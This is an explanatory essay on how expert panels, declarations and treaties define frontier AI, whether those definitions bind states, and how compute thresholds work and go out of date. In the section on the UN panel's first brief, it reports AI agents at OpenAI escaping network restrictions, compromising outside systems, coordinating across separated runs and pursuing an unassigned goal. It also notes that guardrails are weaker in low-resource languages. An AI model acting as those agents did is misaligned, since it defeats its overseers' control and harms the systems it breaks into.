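# Expert panels' definitions of frontier AI and their legal force in international agreements

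## Panels, treaties and what it means to be bound

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models or systems at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to do many different tasks. Governments now turn to scientific advisory panels to learn what these systems can do and how dangerous they might be. These panels are groups of experts who assess evidence or advise states under an international mandate. Members usually serve in a personal capacity, speaking for themselves and not for a government or employer. The United Nations appointed such a panel for AI in February 2026.

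In September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). According to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it. They urged UN members to consider creating a new international body that would write standards, make verification possible and convene states whenever an AI system passed a capability threshold, defined by what the system can do in tests. The leaders did not name the thresholds. Somebody would have to set them, and a panel of scientists is an obvious candidate. Whether a threshold would legally bind a government that rejects it depends on the panel's role and on what the government has agreed to.

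### What an expert body may do

An expert body may assess evidence, recommend a rule or decide on one. Experts who assess evidence report what researchers know, how sure they are and where they disagree, and leave the policy conclusions to their readers. Experts may instead recommend a rule, such as requiring developers to test every model above a certain size before release, which another body then adopts, changes or drops. Central banks are a familiar domestic example of experts deciding on a rule themselves. A committee made up largely of economists votes on the interest rate, and no minister has to approve the result.

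In international bodies, governments mostly keep decisions for themselves. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a white paper written while diplomats were still negotiating the UN panel's mandate, points to civil aviation and nuclear energy. In both fields, specialists do much of the technical work, but governments hold the vote. At the International Civil Aviation Organization, a council of 36 member states appoints the expert Air Navigation Commission. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, a board of 35 member states approves updates to safety standards.

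The European Union's scientific panel on AI is an intermediate case. Its members advise on enforcement and may adopt "qualified alerts" about systemic risks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The law gives these alerts a formal place in enforcement, so they are more than assessments, but the experts who issue them do not write the rules.

A definition can come from any of these roles, which is one source of confusion. In an assessment, "frontier AI" labels the systems chosen for study, but in a rule it determines who has to do what.

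### Treaties, parties and declarations

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, itself a treaty and the main written source of the rules about treaties, uses roughly this definition. The document's title does not matter, so a convention, protocol or charter can be a treaty.

A treaty binds a state only if the state consents to it. Helping to negotiate the text or voting for it at a conference is not enough. For important treaties, a representative usually signs first and the state later ratifies, formally declaring to the other states that it accepts the obligations, often after its parliament has approved. Most multilateral treaties also need a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force. A state is a party once it has consented to the treaty and the treaty is in force for it. A state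 that has signed but not yet ratified has only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. A state that has done neither has no obligations under the treaty, however many others join.

A binding rule creates a legal obligation, and a state that breaches it is internationally responsible, which means it must stop the breach and make good the damage. Whether a rule is binding is separate from whether it is enforced. There is no world police force, and a state may suffer little for breaking a binding rule. States may also follow a non-binding rule faithfully for decades.

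Many treaties also provide for a conference of the parties, a regular meeting where government delegates make decisions under the treaty. Scientific advice often goes to this meeting. How far the meeting's decisions bind a party that voted against them depends on the treaty's terms.

A political declaration, by contrast, creates no legal obligations for the states that endorse it, though it can look much like a treaty. The leaders of nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November 2026. Nine companies also signed it, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories "commit" to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, the publication of non-sensitive test results, and mechanisms for shutting models down. But the declaration has no clause on ratification or entry into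 force, and companies signed it alongside heads of government, which would be very unusual in a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

In a video message to a summit in Barbados later that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the declaration, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such a condition could be very effective, but its legal force would come from the national or European law that restricted market access, and the declaration itself would still not bind anyone.

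### Why companies are one step removed

Companies build nearly all frontier AI, but ordinary treaties place obligations on states. If a treaty required developers to test certain models before release, each party would need a national law imposing the test on developers under its authority, and an agency with the power to check compliance. A developer that skipped the test would break the national law, while a state that failed to pass or enforce that law would break the treaty. The Paris signatories took this approach when they promised compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The European Union is a partial exception. Its regulations can bind companies directly, but only because the member states agreed to this in the Union's founding treaties.

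A treaty therefore has little effect on a company whose home state stays out, unless the company wants to do business in a party's territory. This gap is large in AI. The UN panel's preliminary report, as summarised in UN News' *'The science is here'*, puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, and companies from these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Neither government was among the first signatories of the September call or the Paris declaration. A treaty that neither joins could have many parties but cover very few frontier developers.

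### Sound, influential or binding

People often confuse whether an expert definition is scientifically sound, whether it is influential, and whether it is legally binding.

Other scientists judge whether the definition is sound. They can ask whether it picks out systems that share the property that matters, whether two laboratories applying it to the same model would get the same answer, and how the experts arrived at it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raised a point of this kind in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, within a week of the report's release. They argued that the report left unresolved how the panel's independence "is understood, secured and demonstrated". Their objection does not show that any finding is wrong, but it bears on how far an outsider should take the findings on trust.

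A definition is influential if legislators copy it, companies write it into their policies or diplomats start their drafts from it. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, was making a claim about influence when he described the preliminary report as delivering a shared scientific language for decision-makers. Soundness and influence are in some tension. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance fragile because governments want assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones.

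A definition binds a state only if the state has consented to it, and a lawyer looks for that consent in a treaty clause and a record of the state's acceptance. Many careful definitions in scientific journals oblige no one, while a voting age of eighteen is law in most countries even though nobody thinks people acquire political judgement on that birthday. So a government can hold a scientifically weak position on what counts as frontier AI without breaching any obligation, and it can be in breach of a rule even if the drafters chose the threshold badly.

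### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to the UN library's record. The Assembly can set up bodies inside the UN, but its resolutions to states on matters like AI policy are recommendations and create no legal duties for those states.

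Under the resolution, the Panel has 40 members, who serve in their personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may be a UN employee, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Of the roles above, the Panel's is to assess. Its main task is to produce one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" summary report a year, which synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also produce thematic briefs. The Assembly limited the Panel's work to the non-military domain, and the United Nations says in its published answers to common questions that the Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

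An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Inquirer reported that two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates with the UN's digital technology office. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 40 names. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The US representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had serious reservations about an expert whom Russia had nominated.

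This vote has limited significance. The two states opposed the appointments, but neither had forced a vote on the resolution itself the previous August. The 117 states that voted in favour are as free to disregard the Panel's findings as the two that voted against. But the US objection does show that the country with most of the computing power is unlikely to treat those findings as authoritative merely because the UN appointed the Panel.

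The final design also differs from what Morse and colleagues had proposed. They wanted a working group on capabilities and risks that could offer an agreed definition of risk and possible thresholds for evaluating capabilities, and a council of 40 member states to approve the annual report. The council would have been able to amend the text by a two-thirds majority, and any state on it could have added a footnote of dissent. The Assembly provided for neither body. The Panel has no instruction to define frontier AI or set thresholds, although its members can discuss either in a thematic brief, and the United Nations states that the Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This protects the science from bargaining, but it also means that no government has endorsed the Panel's wording, so a state that dislikes a definition can truthfully say it never accepted it.

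The resolution also sets out no procedure for settling disagreements among the panel's 40 members. On the day they were appointed, the British representative urged them to agree on how to handle disagreements and to publish the procedure. In March 2026 the members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July, and CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives May 2027 as the expected date for the first full report to reach governments. Governments will hear it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of up to two days that, unlike a conference of the parties, is not based on a treaty.

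The Panel's second thematic brief, of 22 November 2026, gives an idea of what "non-prescriptive" means in practice. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the members told countries they could use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build their own, and should choose according to the problem, their resources and their national priorities. This is fairly pointed advice for a government thinking of buying its way to the frontier, but it leaves the choice to each country.

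Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an older project that readers may confuse with the Panel. It has no General Assembly mandate. It began at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks, and the United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver the report. About 100 experts contributed to the 2025 edition, with support from a secretariat in the UK's AI Safety Institute and an advisory panel of representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Like the UN panel's reports, it makes no policy recommendations. Its standing comes from the quality of its synthesis and from the governments that chose to back it.

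Neither body can currently oblige a state to do anything about frontier AI. That could change if governments wrote a treaty that gave a panel a role. At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked them to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Suppose they succeed, and each party promises to have frontier AI systems tested before release. A panel then announces which systems count as frontier AI. A developer in one of these states has a new model just above the panel's threshold, and the state objects that the threshold is wrong and the model is not frontier AI. The scientific argument might take years to settle, and the developer wants to release the model before then. The legal question is whether the state must have the model tested first.

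## How today's panels and declarations define frontier AI

No expert body has yet announced a threshold like the one in that example. Governments, companies and scientists have described frontier AI many times since 2023, mostly as the best general-purpose models of the moment. But an official could seldom decide from these descriptions alone whether a particular model qualified.

### Matching the most advanced models

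In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". It also includes some narrow AI (AI built for a specific kind of task) whose capabilities could cause harm.

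The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it means November 2023, the description now covers many ordinary models, because the whole field has improved since then. If it means the day someone applies the description, a model can stop qualifying when a competitor releases a better one, even though the first model is as dangerous as before. The governments also gave no method for comparing two models when one is better at biology and the other at programming. They didn't need to settle these points in 2023, because they were agreeing to study risks together and no duty depended on the answer.

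At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. Their definition kept the comparison with the most advanced models but left out narrow AI and the troublesome word "today's". It also covered "models or systems", where a system is a model together with the software around it. Each company promised to set thresholds for risks that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. A company therefore has to decide which models the promise covers and at what point it should hold a model back. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 notes that developers still define these risk thresholds themselves, "without standardized evaluation or external verification".

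The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second full edition of Bengio's other project, came out in February 2026 and covers general-purpose AI. An earlier edition's glossary treated frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, which is close to the Bletchley Declaration's description. This wording is precise enough for a review of research, because the writers only have to decide which studies to discuss, and including a borderline model has no consequences for its developer.

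### The UN Panel's vocabulary

The UN Panel's July report has three categories of AI, each narrower than the last. The broadest is AI systems, which the members describe as machine systems that "broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Such systems infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations, actions or decisions, and they differ in how autonomous and adaptable they are. The category includes both spam filters and the largest language models.

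The members next define general-purpose AI, the main topic of the report, as AI that can perform, or adapt to, a wide variety of tasks. They contrast it with task-specific AI, which brings measurable benefits when the task is well defined, the data exist and an institution can deploy it deliberately. General-purpose systems are more flexible, but the members think these systems raise different governance problems.

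"Frontier" is the narrowest category and the least developed. The members refer to "the most capable 'frontier' models" in a passage about how few countries have the expertise to assess them, but they attach no number to the term and name no test that a model must pass. To count models, they use a different label, "notable" AI models, taken from a work they cite. On that count, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, institutions in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. The members also write that only a handful of actors have ever trained a frontier model, so these notable models can hardly all be frontier models, and the figures do not give the number of frontier models in the world.

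The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief concerns an incident between May and July in which AI agents under training and evaluation at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools available to it. According to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members found that the governance challenge is moving from AI models to AI agents.

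This changes what a definition has to count. A developer can test a model once, before release, but the same model can then run a translation service or, with a web browser, a command line and a long list of permissions, an agent that breaks into another company's servers. A treaty covering only models might miss this difference, while one covering agents would require someone to consider each combination of model, tools and permissions. Groups of agents make this harder still. In the OpenAI incident, agents communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate, so evaluators would have learned little about what the group could do by testing one agent alone.

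The members also define loss of control as a situation in which people have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. This is the most precise definition in the Panel's work so far, but it would make a poor definition of frontier AI because whether people can stop a system depends partly on who is running it. A careful laboratory might keep control of an agent that a careless one would lose. The definition looks better suited to, for example, deciding when an incident is serious enough for states to meet.

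In the brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel's members contrast a traditional system, which gives wrong answers because it lacks knowledge or makes random mistakes, with a capable one whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions. Better planning and problem-solving can reduce the mistakes but make the conflict worse. Two systems with the same test scores could therefore pose very different risks. A capability threshold would treat them alike, which may be acceptable if the only consequence is closer inspection.

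The Panel issued this brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same address. That is sensible for scientists writing quickly about a recent event, but a lawyer borrowing a definition from the brief would have to record which version it came from.

The second brief, of November 2026, uses "frontier" mainly by contrast. Xinhua quoted the Panel's members as saying that countries can benefit from "narrower, task-specific AI systems" or from adapting existing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Task-specific AI differs from frontier AI in what it can do, but "open-weight" describes who can obtain a model, so an open-weight model can also be among the most capable in the world. This overlap does little harm in advice on national AI spending, but it would matter a great deal in a safety rule because, according to the Panel's July comparison,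 developers of open-weight models have almost no ability to prevent misuse after release.

The second brief also contains the closest thing to a norm in the Panel's work. The members wrote that countries can pursue the cheaper routes while ensuring that frontier models have effective guardrails before and during deployment, but did not specify which models need them. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, warns that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. Evaluators who test a model only in English could therefore misclassify it.

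### The Panel's disclaimer

UN News (2026) describes the Panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory", and the Panel makes the same point in a disclaimer at the front of its July report. The report represents a broad consensus among the members, but no member has to endorse every point. It does not represent the views of the United Nations or of any government. Under the disclaimer, the publication also "does not affect the position of any State Member of the United Nations" on multilateral agreements.

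This last statement matters most here because governments could cite it as evidence, although it probably changes nothing in law. The Panel has no power to alter a state's treaty obligations, with or without the disclaimer. But if one government claimed that the Panel had settled the meaning of "frontier AI" in some agreement, another could reply that the Panel had expressly declined to do so. States could still copy the Panel's wording into a later treaty, and the disclaimer would then be irrelevant.

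### How the OECD definition became law

Something like this has already happened with the broader term "AI system". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a Recommendation on AI in May 2019 and revised its definition in November 2023. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment and creates no legal duty. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares several later versions of the definition. The table below shows the parts that changed and adds the Council of Europe's treaty on AI.

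| Text | Objectives | Autonomy | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | None; political commitment |
| OECD Recommendation, revised 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | None; political commitment |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Law throughout the EU |
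| Council of Europe Framework Convention, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" | Binds its parties once it is in force |
| UN Panel's July report, 2026 | Not mentioned | "varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness" | None |

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it tied its definition of AI to a list of programming techniques in an annex. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states' governments replaced this with wording close to the OECD's 2023 revision, but kept "designed to operate", which the OECD had just dropped. The definition became law because these two institutions adopted the Act in 2024. If the OECD changes its wording again, the Act will stay the same until European lawmakers amend it.

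The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states concerned mainly with human rights. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence follows the OECD's revised definition almost word for word, and the official explanatory report names the OECD as the source. Under that report, parties may make the definition more specific in their own law, but they may not limit its scope to exempt a system that the convention covers.

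The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. Signing alone did not bind them. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members, before it enters into force. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the list of ratifications, where readers can check whether the definition binds a given state.

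The United States belongs to the OECD, supported its Recommendation on AI and signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI. None of these acts makes the OECD's definition of an AI system binding on the United States, and American lawmakers did not adopt the wording themselves. An American company that sells an AI system in the EU must still work with almost the same definition, because European lawmakers put it in the AI Act, which applies to products on the European market.

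The OECD definition that entered law covers AI in general and was designed to include nearly all of it. That breadth made agreement relatively easy, because the definition does not single out any country's companies. A definition of frontier AI would apply to a few developers, most of them in two countries, so the OECD's success is only weak evidence that a frontier definition could also become law.

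### Did the Panel leave people out?

Salvaggio made his comparison to criticise the Panel. He argues that definitions have gradually dropped references to people since 2019. The OECD's first version mentioned human-defined objectives and the design of the system. The 2023 revision removed both, EU lawmakers restored the reference to design, and the Panel then omitted both design and objectives. The Panel also wrote that modern systems learn from "experience represented by data". Salvaggio regards this as an ideological step that makes AI look like an independent living thing and draws attention away from the companies that build it. He accepts that some vagueness helps a definition remain usable as technology changes, but does not think this justifies omitting the people who create the technology.

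The worry is practical because legislators copy definitions, as the OECD's history shows, and a law that treats AI as something that acts by itself may make it easier for a developer to disclaim what its product did. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a related complaint in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that the OpenAI incident was a failure of corporate oversight, and that the Panel's September brief had presented it primarily as a failure to align the model and had sidelined ordinary corporate liability.

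Several points count in the Panel's favor. Its description appears in a short introductory passage headed "What is artificial intelligence?", is qualified with "broadly speaking", and was never meant as statutory language. Elsewhere in the July report, the members write that private firms make the decisions about safeguards and release, and that teaching the public about AI is no substitute for developer responsibility. Salvaggio himself quotes a passage in which they trace harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The press release on the September brief likewise presents neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the incident, before discussing the agents' goals.

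The older wording, which required "human-defined objectives", also has a weakness. According to the September brief, the agents at OpenAI collectively pursued a goal that their developers had not assigned. A developer might argue that such an agent was no longer legally an AI system. That argument ought to fail, because humans had defined the original task, but drafters would do well to avoid wording that invites it. Leaving humans out of the definition can widen what the law covers and make it harder for a company to avoid regulation.

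Legal drafters normally deal with responsibility in a separate clause from the definition. The EU AI Act, for example, defines an AI system separately from its "provider", the person or company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. Most of the duties fall on the provider. Salvaggio's objection is therefore stronger as a warning against copying the Panel's sentence into a law without such a clause than as a judgement on the whole report.

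The word "learn" may be a bigger problem for a drafter than the omission of humans. Many models stop learning in the ordinary sense once training ends, because the developer fixes their parameters before release. A government trying to avoid its obligations could argue that such a model no longer learns and so falls outside the definition. The OECD's wording avoids this problem because it requires a system to infer outputs from inputs and treats adaptiveness after deployment as variable.

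### The calls of autumn 2026

Political leaders returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. The Élysée published the text from Macron's meeting of 9 November as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while Government.nl lists it as a declaration under "diplomatic statement". The Bridgetown summit followed in Barbados on 23 November. The later totals in the table come from Gill, the UN envoy, who gave them three days before the summit, as reported in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

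| Text or proposal | Who endorsed it | How it identifies the systems | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission at first; 32 states and the Commission by 20 November | "Frontier AI models" and "capability thresholds", both undefined | No |
| Paris Call | 17 states and 10 developers by 20 November | "Frontier models", introduced without a definition | No |
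| Bridgetown proposal for a risk management framework | No negotiated text planned | Left to later discussion | No; Gill said "it's not a treaty" |

The Call for Control is about a page long and uses several terms for what should be controlled: "frontier AI models", "capable AI systems" and "frontier technologies". The signatories apparently intended no difference between these terms, but in a treaty, lawyers would assume that different words had different meanings and would argue about each. The signatories also ask companies for "mandatory" testing before deployment, but the Call contains no means of making it mandatory. Guterres welcomed the initiative on the day of its launch and repeated its idea of an institution that would convene states when systems cross capability thresholds. In the same statement, according to WAM (2026), he welcomed the Panel's September brief and encouraged experts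 from frontier laboratories and AI safety institutes to engage with the Panel. He did not propose that the Panel set the thresholds.

The Paris signatories came closer to explaining what would make a system an international concern. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reported that evaluations are to pay particular attention to loss of control and to malicious use in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. A drafter could build a capability threshold from this list, but would still have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much and how evaluators should measure it. The signatories promised a common evaluation framework that would draw on the existing international network of AI safety institutes and similar bodies. If the institutes use the same tests for several years, their practice may define "frontier" more precisely than any declaration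 has.

Even the signatories are not yet close to agreeing on a single line. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. It also reported that the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. The US treasury secretary attended, according to ABC Color, but attending commits a government to even less than endorsing does.

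The Bridgetown proposal is the least developed of the three. Gill described it to reporters as a framework that countries could use to build national AI safety infrastructure, and Guterres planned to tell the summit that no single approach could fit every country. The organisers expected pledges and calls to action but planned no negotiated outcome. Such a framework could work even if countries defined frontier AI differently, which would make it easier to accept. It would also let a developer's home state decide that a model was not frontier AI while neighbouring states decided that it was.

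The United States and China announced an AI dialogue in September. Axios reported that Washington calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement, as carried by The Express Tribune, refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. Read literally, the American name covers far fewer systems than the Chinese one, and perhaps none that exist yet. Neither name is a definition, so officials could not use either to decide whether a developer had to report a new model.

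## Turning frontier AI into a measurable threshold

An official deciding whether a developer must report a new model needs something to measure. The main candidates are the amount of computing used to train the model, its test results, its rank among the best current models, and its presence on a list of names. Each would put the boundary of frontier AI in a different place, and each depends on evidence that the developer usually has to supply.

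### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week.

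For a language model, two numbers are enough for a good estimate. One is the number of parameters, the numerical values inside the model that training adjusts. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. When the model reads a token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much work, so four more operations. The total is six for every parameter and every token:

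training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act and below the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is almost exactly this size. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, used the model's parameters and data to estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

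When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models now do, the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the better estimate, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10²⁵. A treaty that used the formula would need to specify which parameters to count, because the two results differ by a factor of 18 and fall on opposite sides of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

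Compute appeals to regulators because it tracks capability fairly well. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts its data, and better prediction tends to bring greater capability. Heim and Koessler add that developers can estimate training compute before training starts, that the calculation takes little work, and that a high enough threshold exempts small companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at the governor's request, lists similar strengths. Both sources recommend a compute threshold only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

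An inspector could check a developer's figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of full speed that the chips achieved. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ run above would occupy 19,000 A100 chips for ten weeks at full speed, and longer in practice, because training never reaches full speed. Cloud companies could confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long, without seeing the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify a declared figure, or even to confirm that a developer has disclosed all its large training runs.

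Without such access, outsiders have to estimate compute, often roughly. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or some 24 times as much, but that estimate relies on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known models. It gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so an outsider could not tell whether the model exceeded a 10²⁶ threshold. Epoch AI's list of models at roughly GPT-4's scale or larger, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 entries estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. It believes another 22 models are below that threshold but cannot be sure.

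Developers have also found ways to improve a model without a matching increase in training compute, a problem that better access to records would not solve. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, which it outperformed on many useful tasks, such as coding. Developers had previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the long initial run on general data, as for the post-training that refines the result. Around September 2024, they learned to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs afterwards, so GPT-5 may turn out to be an exception. Even so, a legal threshold set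 between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the stronger GPT-5.

Drafters also have to decide what counts as training. A developer may use a large model to write training text for a small one, or to teach it directly, a technique known as distillation. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. If the teacher's compute does not count, the student can be far below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a frontier-level model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using much more compute when the model is run. None of the regimes that *Beyond Training* compares attaches obligations to the last technique.

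### How a fixed line ages

Suppose negotiators set a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because models with a certain dangerous capability currently need that much compute. Better algorithms and data then reduce the requirement. If it falls threefold a year, a developer can reach the same capability two years later with 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it falls sixfold a year, the developer needs 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

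The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a set performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The sixfold rate is the central estimate of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used a broader measure of capability and gave a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, lead author of both papers, reported published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess was about tenfold, and he warned that it might change from day to day.

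| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Above a 10²⁵ line? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Barely |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Tenfold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10²² FLOP | No |

So even a negotiator who set the line ten times lower, at 10²⁵, would gain about two years of protection at the threefold rate and less at the others. Negotiators also could not safely fix a yearly reduction in advance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains came mostly from rare changes in model design, with long periods of small refinements in between, and that the size of the gains depended on the scale of training. Lowering the line by the same fraction every year would therefore make it too strict in most years and too lax after a breakthrough.

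The effect on inspection is just as large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at the threefold rate, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later. Many more organisations own 1,000 chips than 10,000, so inspectors would have to watch a growing number of sites to detect the same capability.

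The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator with a small staff would want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable.

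The two trends imply opposite changes to the threshold, as Heim and Koessler point out. Which one should guide it depends on the threshold's purpose. The threshold has to rise as leading developers use more compute if frontier AI means the leading models, but it has to fall if the term means models that can do a particular kind of harm and that ability comes to require less compute. If a treaty gave a number without stating its purpose, later experts could not tell whether an outdated threshold was too low or too high.

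### Testing what a model can do

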